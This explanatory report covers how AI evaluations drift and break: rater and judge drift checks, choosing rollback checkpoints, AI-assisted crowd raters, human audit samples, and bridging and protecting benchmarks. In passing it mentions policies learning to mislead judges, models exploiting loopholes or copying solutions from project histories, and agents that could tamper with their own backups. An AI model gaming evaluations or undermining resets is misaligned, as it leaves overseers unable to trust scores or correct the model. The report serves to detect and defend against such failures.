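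School examiners have long used part of this design. NAEP, the US national school assessment, mixes pupils' answers from an earlier year into its current marking and compares the new scores with the old ones. NCES, the agency that runs the assessment, explains on its page *t statistics* that raters stop if the average difference is more than 1.5 times its standard error. They resume only after their supervisors have agreed on a remedy, usually discussion or retraining. The threshold is deliberately sensitive, and on large samples it stops about 15% of rating sessions that have nothing wrong with them.

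Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of old answers can create an apparent shift. Suppose raters pass borderline answers half the time, and a team picks 100 of these to mark again, 90 of which passed before. About 50 will pass this time, so the raters will seem much stricter even though they haven't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato avoid this by taking answers with the same original score and comparing the new scores with second opinions from the time of the first marking. In the crossed design, both groups mark everything afresh, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on old scores.

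Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, automated a related check for language models used as judges. The judge regularly re-marks a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because the answers stay the same, if the judge's marks on them change, the judge must have changed. Li tested this with 200 fixed answers, re-marking one for every five new items. In 60 simulated streams of ratings, Li replaced the judge with a newer version from the same model family, and the check detected the replacement every time.

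Too few checks can be worse than none. Li also made the judge harsher. With 50 fixed answers re-marked a quarter as often, the system wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team that believed this result would have rolled back a healthy policy.

As with human raters, a fixed set of old answers can't show whether a policy has learned to mislead an unchanged judge, so the crossed design also needs new answers from the current policy to questions whose correct answers are known.

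### Choosing a checkpoint

A reset works only if the checkpoint predates the damage, and the damage usually starts before anyone notices it. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblins in November 2025 and says they may have begun earlier. It found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4.

A team that has kept its checkpoints can test them with questions whose answers are known. If damage only ever grows, the team can start in the middle and halve the range each time, finding the first damaged checkpoint among 64 in about six tests. But damage can also recede and return. A test of Wu and Tang's models at step 20, between their two periods of tampering, would have found them honest. Beigi and colleagues also found that a model can stop exploiting a loophole while keeping the knowledge of how to do so. A more demanding test is to train a copy of the checkpoint briefly on the old flawed gauge and compare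 how quickly the fault returns with how quickly it appears in a copy known to be clean.

Resetting to an earlier checkpoint is safer but discards more training. Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and discovers at step 1,000 that something went wrong between steps 300 and 600. Returning to step 300 discards 700 steps of training, including anything useful the policy learned from sound rewards in that time. Wolf and colleagues' policies recovered best after restarting from the original model, which discards the most training.

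The system must also be unable to alter the checkpoints. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the main data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure. A coding agent that can write to its own backups, or to the known answers used to test them, could undermine a reset in the same way.

### How fresh the raters are

A new rater may already share the experienced raters' habits. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 63% of 2,500 workers on the research platform Prolific said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If everyday chatbot use has changed what people consider a good answer, hiring new raters won't restore the earlier standard. The crossed design would show no difference between new and experienced raters, because both groups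 would have changed. In the invented example, both might approve 35% of the earlier checkpoint's wrong answers, and only a record of the original 20% approval rate would reveal the shift.

Fresh raters can also share the working conditions of the raters they replace. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that annotation companies may move the same workers between safety labelling and preference ranking, so a new team from the same supplier may already be under the same strain.

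Who wrote the prompt may also matter. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own prompts encourage sycophancy. John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, shares that suspicion in a quote published by Interconnects, a newsletter about AI. If they are right, a fresh rater should have no stake in the question, unlike the users in OpenAI's trial.

Some raters also hand the work to an AI model, so the team gets a model's ratings while believing they are a person's. If the model is related to the policy, it may favour the policy's answers, as Li and colleagues' judges favoured their own student models.

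Sehgal and colleagues measured how often this happens by matching 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Over two-thirds had used it to help with a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The researchers detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found far more suspected AI use on one platform. Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs such as pasted text. Suspected AI use was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers came from AI, and each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

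The effect on ratings depends heavily on what share of them are AI-assisted. If AI-assisted raters approve wrong answers 50 percentage points more often than other raters, the overall approval rate for wrong answers rises by half a point when 1% of ratings are AI-assisted and by 40 points when 80% are.

Neither study looked at professional contractors who rate model outputs. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, and carefully rating long answers takes longer and pays better. They also counted only ChatGPT use, although most of the workers used other AI services too.

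Current safeguards are poorly suited to this problem. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, but Prolific's detector covers only free text. Researchers almost always paid for AI-assisted work, including all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision and instructions banning AI. Xu and Malkin found that disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality.

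Checking workers may be more effective than checking single ratings. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate of such submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. A team would first have to identify these workers, for example by recording keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend, or by including questions to which popular chatbots are known to give the same wrong answer.

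### A standing human-reviewed sample

Most of these checks need a record from before the damage, so a team has to start keeping one before it suspects a problem. One solution is to have careful reviewers continuously judge a small random sample of the policy's answers, even when the measurement channel seems sound.

A random sample of human reviews can correct an automated judge's average score as well as test it. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers and the average is 75. Reviewers score a random 500 of these, averaging 15 points lower than the judge did on the same answers. The best estimate of the average reviewers would give all 10,000 is then 60. If the gap between judge and reviewer has a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*.

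The team can correct the judge's scores without knowing why they are wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of a student testing whether a plain-writing setting improves a system's answers. The student's judge favours long answers, so it marks the plain ones down. To correct this, the student scores 15 randomly chosen answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. The correction works even if the student never discovers that the judge favours length.

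Random human audits also work when every automated judge fails in the same way, which was the weakness of the panels Kohli studied. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested audits of 5%, 10% and 15% of answers. The method kept its statistical guarantee when all the judges gave scores that were too high, when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all erred on the same 8% of cases. Bad judges only increased the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

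However, the guarantee holds only if the human labels are correct. If the policy's answers mislead the reviewers as well, the correction will reproduce their error. The money a team saves by reviewing only 5% of answers is therefore best spent on giving those reviewers more time, better tools and known-answer questions of their own.

Random samples also give unreliable estimates of how often rare failures are caught. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 answers contain a defect, so a random 100 will include about two defective answers. Missing one of the two changes the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. A team that cares about such defects has to seek out more examples and then weight the results to reflect how rare the defects are.

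*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends 30 to 50 items for simple labels in a fixed set that an automated judge re-marks over time. It also recommends never altering the set and deciding in advance how much drift to accept. Deciding in advance is sensible, because a team under pressure to launch can easily explain away a small shift. But 30 to 50 items looks like too few, since Li's system, with 50 fixed answers and infrequent checks, detected the new version of the judge in only 7% of runs.

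## Retiring and replacing benchmarks

Developers can't make a leaked public test secret again, so they usually replace it. This stops its inflated scores from misleading people, but it doesn't show how good the models were while the test was in use, and scores on the new test can't be compared directly with the old ones. If a model scored 80% on the old test and its successor scores 50% on the new one, developers can't tell from those scores alone whether the new test is harder, the old score was inflated, or the successor is worse.

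Breaks in a benchmark series are common. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one index. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the index has had three named versions since 2024, and the firm has changed its scale at least five more times without changing the version name. When the scale changed, the typical model kept between 56% and 88% of its score, depending on the change. Anyone who plotted the published scores as one series would have seen them drop suddenly, although the models had not changed.

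### Running both tests on the same models

*Bridging* repairs the break by running the old and new tests on the same frozen models, whose weights no longer change. Each model's ability stays the same, so any difference between its two scores comes from the tests or from chance.

FrontierCode grades whether a software project's maintainers would accept the code a model writes. The second version has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published eight models' scores on both versions, which provides the data for a small bridge study linking them.

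| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

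The weaker models mostly lost more points, so subtracting a fixed amount from an old score doesn't give the new one. A straight line fits seven of the eight models to within 2 points, with each point on the old version corresponding to about 2.6 on the new. The exception is SWE-2, which dropped from third place to sixth and scored 10 points below the line's prediction of about 34%. The table can't show whether its old score was too high or the new tasks need skills it lacks.

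Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the link between two versions of a test as

$$g(Y_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,g(Y_{\text{old}})+\epsilon,$$

where $Y$ is a score, $g$ converts it to a chosen scale and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\beta$ is 1, the change of test moves every model by the same amount on that scale, and one correction is enough. Costa applied this to the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both versions of METR's measure. On a logarithmic scale $\beta$ was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

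Seven systems are too few for a precise link. Costa estimates that detecting a $\beta$ that differs from 1 by 10% would take between 23 and 31 shared systems, and recommends choosing them in advance to cover the whole range of old scores. The value of $\beta$ also depends on the scale used. For six systems that took both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, $\beta$ was 1.31 with plain percentages and 0.98 with log-odds. The new test therefore seems to stretch the gaps between models on the first scale but to move them all equally on the second.

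*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that a team can compare models that have taken different tests. If models A and B took the first test, and B and C took the second, B's results connect A with C. But if B had memorised answers to the first test, the scale would place A too low relative to C.

Any bridge has this weakness if its models had seen the old test's answers. A team that suspects a leak can build the bridge from models that finished training before the old test appeared. In an invented example, three such models score 40, 50 and 60 on the old test and 20, 30 and 40 on the new one. A current model scores 85 on the old test and 50 on the new one. The older models all scored 20 points higher on the old test, so a score of 50 on the new test corresponds to 70 on the old, and memorised answers may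 account for about 15 points of the current model's old score. The estimate is rough because none of the older models scored above 60 on the old test, and the pattern may not hold beyond that. The team also needs access to the older models, which companies often withdraw.

### The replacement that OpenAI recommended and then dropped

Bridging shows how two tests relate, but not whether the new one is good. SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, was an obvious successor to SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with flawed tests and leaked answers. It had 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while Verified had 500, all in Python, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* when it adopted the test for its public dashboard. On 23 February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended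 SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI had checked the new test for leaks and found some, but they were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix.

The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that post to 8 July.

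An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

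OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned, and some descriptions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs passed. Other descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description asked for one space while the hidden test required two.

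OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. The faults it reported were mainly defects that had been in the tasks from the start, so they are a bias rather than corruption. The case is evidence that a replacement benchmark needs its own audit before people rely on it, not that optimisation pressure damaged SWE-Bench Pro.

At 80.3%, the best model passed about 587 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, but the agent review found that fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers named it as the main fault in about 69. The model must therefore have passed a few dozen tasks with other faults. It may have inferred missing details from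 the surrounding code, remembered them from training or found them somewhere it was not supposed to look.

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. If training taught the models to look there, the part of the error due to copying is corruption.

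Artificial Analysis replaced the test with another, DeepSWE, and the ranking changed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Outside corroboration is useful here because a developer has a reason to drop a test on which its product does badly, and someone outside OpenAI did reach a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because it excludes tasks that were too easy to pass.

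### Protecting a new test

Test makers have several ways to stop answers from leaking, and each has a price.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private authorship | The answers are not already on the web | Takes a lot of expert time |
| Sealed questions and answers | Copies are less likely to spread | Outsiders can't check the test for faults |
| Canary strings | Developers can cheaply filter out copies of the test | Copies without the string get through |
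| Regularly renewed questions | Memorised answers soon lose their value | Every renewal breaks the series of scores |
| Expert grading | Unexpected but correct answers can pass | Slow and expensive, and experts can make mistakes |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to write benchmark tasks privately. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in FrontierCode's first version. The total is more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

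Part of that time went into preventing the faults that OpenAI later found in SWE-Bench Pro. Each author tried to pass their own task with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes tests that check too little. They also wrote a correct solution that differed from the expected one, which exposes tests that are too strict. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

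The tasks still come from public projects, so models may know the surrounding code. However, Cognition says the reference solution differs from the change the project made in 80% of the second version's tasks. A model that only recalled the original change might therefore fail.

Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private. Google has sealed most of *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, leaving about 20% public (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). A serious drawback of sealing is that it prevents audits like the LessWrong one, which was possible only because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were public. Sealed questions can also leak, because testers have to send them to the model, often on its developer's own servers, and the developer could keep a copy.

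*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from Scale AI and CAIS, combines the two approaches. Its makers published 2,500 questions and kept a private set of equal difficulty. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it had probably memorised some of the public ones. Publication also let outsiders report errors, which the makers then removed. But Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports no scores on the private set. In September 2026, a newer version called HLE-Rolling replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set, and those questions can no longer be used to check for memorisation once they are public.

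A *canary string* is an unusual sequence of characters that test makers put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for published tests. The filter works only if everyone who copies the test keeps the string and every developer searches for it. It also misses related material that was never part of the test, such as the Django release notes that helped GPT-5.2.

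Benchmarks can be renewed continuously, as with HLE-Rolling, or through new editions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE-Diamond (another version of HLE) and FrontierCode 2.0 as current tests, and the original HLE and FrontierCode 1.1 as "legacy" evaluations. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is looking for new questions through a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes.

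Makers of renewed tests often keep only questions that current models get wrong, which creates a bias of its own. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues required that at least one of five models make at least one error in four tries. A model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time will make at least one error in four tries on about a third of such questions. The rule keeps these questions, on which the model was right in only 71% of the original tries but will be right in about 90% of new ones. A team that compared the two figures would see a 19-point improvement even though the model had not changed. For the same reason, models that helped select a test's questions are a poor choice for a bridge.

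*Humanity's First Exam* also groups its questions into families of four variants. A model that has memorised one question can still fail the other three. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. This stricter score can still separate models after the ordinary score saturates. A team can calculate both from the same answers, so adding the stricter score doesn't interrupt the series of ordinary scores.

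Expert grading suits tasks with many acceptable answers. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this is resource-intensive. Expert grading avoids the problem of tests that require one specific function name, but it brings back the weaknesses of human raters, whom a policy can learn to mislead.

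### An old test given to new pupils

A retired test may become accurate again, and the best-known example comes from schools. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a large, poor urban school district in the United States that published its schools' test results and treated them as a measure of success. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990, the researchers gave the old mathematics and reading tests to a new group of third-graders.

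The table gives the median school's score in *grade equivalents*, where 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is one school month.

| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test again, 1990 | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then recovered within three years. Part of the fall came from the new test's more recent and more demanding national norms. But in 1990, 840 pupils in 36 schools also did four months worse on the old test than pupils had in 1986. The norms can't explain that drop, because the test and its norms were the same both times. Koretz and colleagues conclude that teachers had been preparing pupils for whichever test counted.

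To check whether the pupils had simply tried less hard on a test that didn't matter, the researchers gave some of them a second form of the new test a few weeks after the official one. The scores were almost identical. The researchers also wrote their own mathematics test. Pupils who took it scored seven months lower than on the district's new test, and a separate group scored seven months lower on the old test. Nobody had prepared the pupils for the researchers' test or the old one, and the scores on both indicated that the official result was too high.

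The evidence about 1986 is weaker because no second test from that year exists, so mathematical ability may really have declined by 1990. Reading scores don't show the full pattern, since they fell when the test changed and hardly recovered. The results are preliminary and cover one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on inflated test scores, objects that the study names neither the district nor the tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, but the missing names make their findings hard for others to check.

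If the 1986 scores were inflated, the old test could become accurate again because different pupils were taking it. Most of the 1990 third-graders had not started school when the district last used the old test, and their teachers had spent four years preparing classes for a different one. The pupils affected by the earlier preparation were now in higher grades.

A language model that keeps its weights is more like one of the 1986 pupils retaking the same test, because it may retain some of the answers. A model trained from scratch is like a new pupil only if the old answers appear nowhere in its training data, including in text that contaminated models generated.

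A developer could repeat the 1990 check on a current model only with questions from the old test that never became public, so the check is impossible if the test's makers published everything. *Humanity's First Exam* should have about 435 such questions, as long as Google keeps them private.
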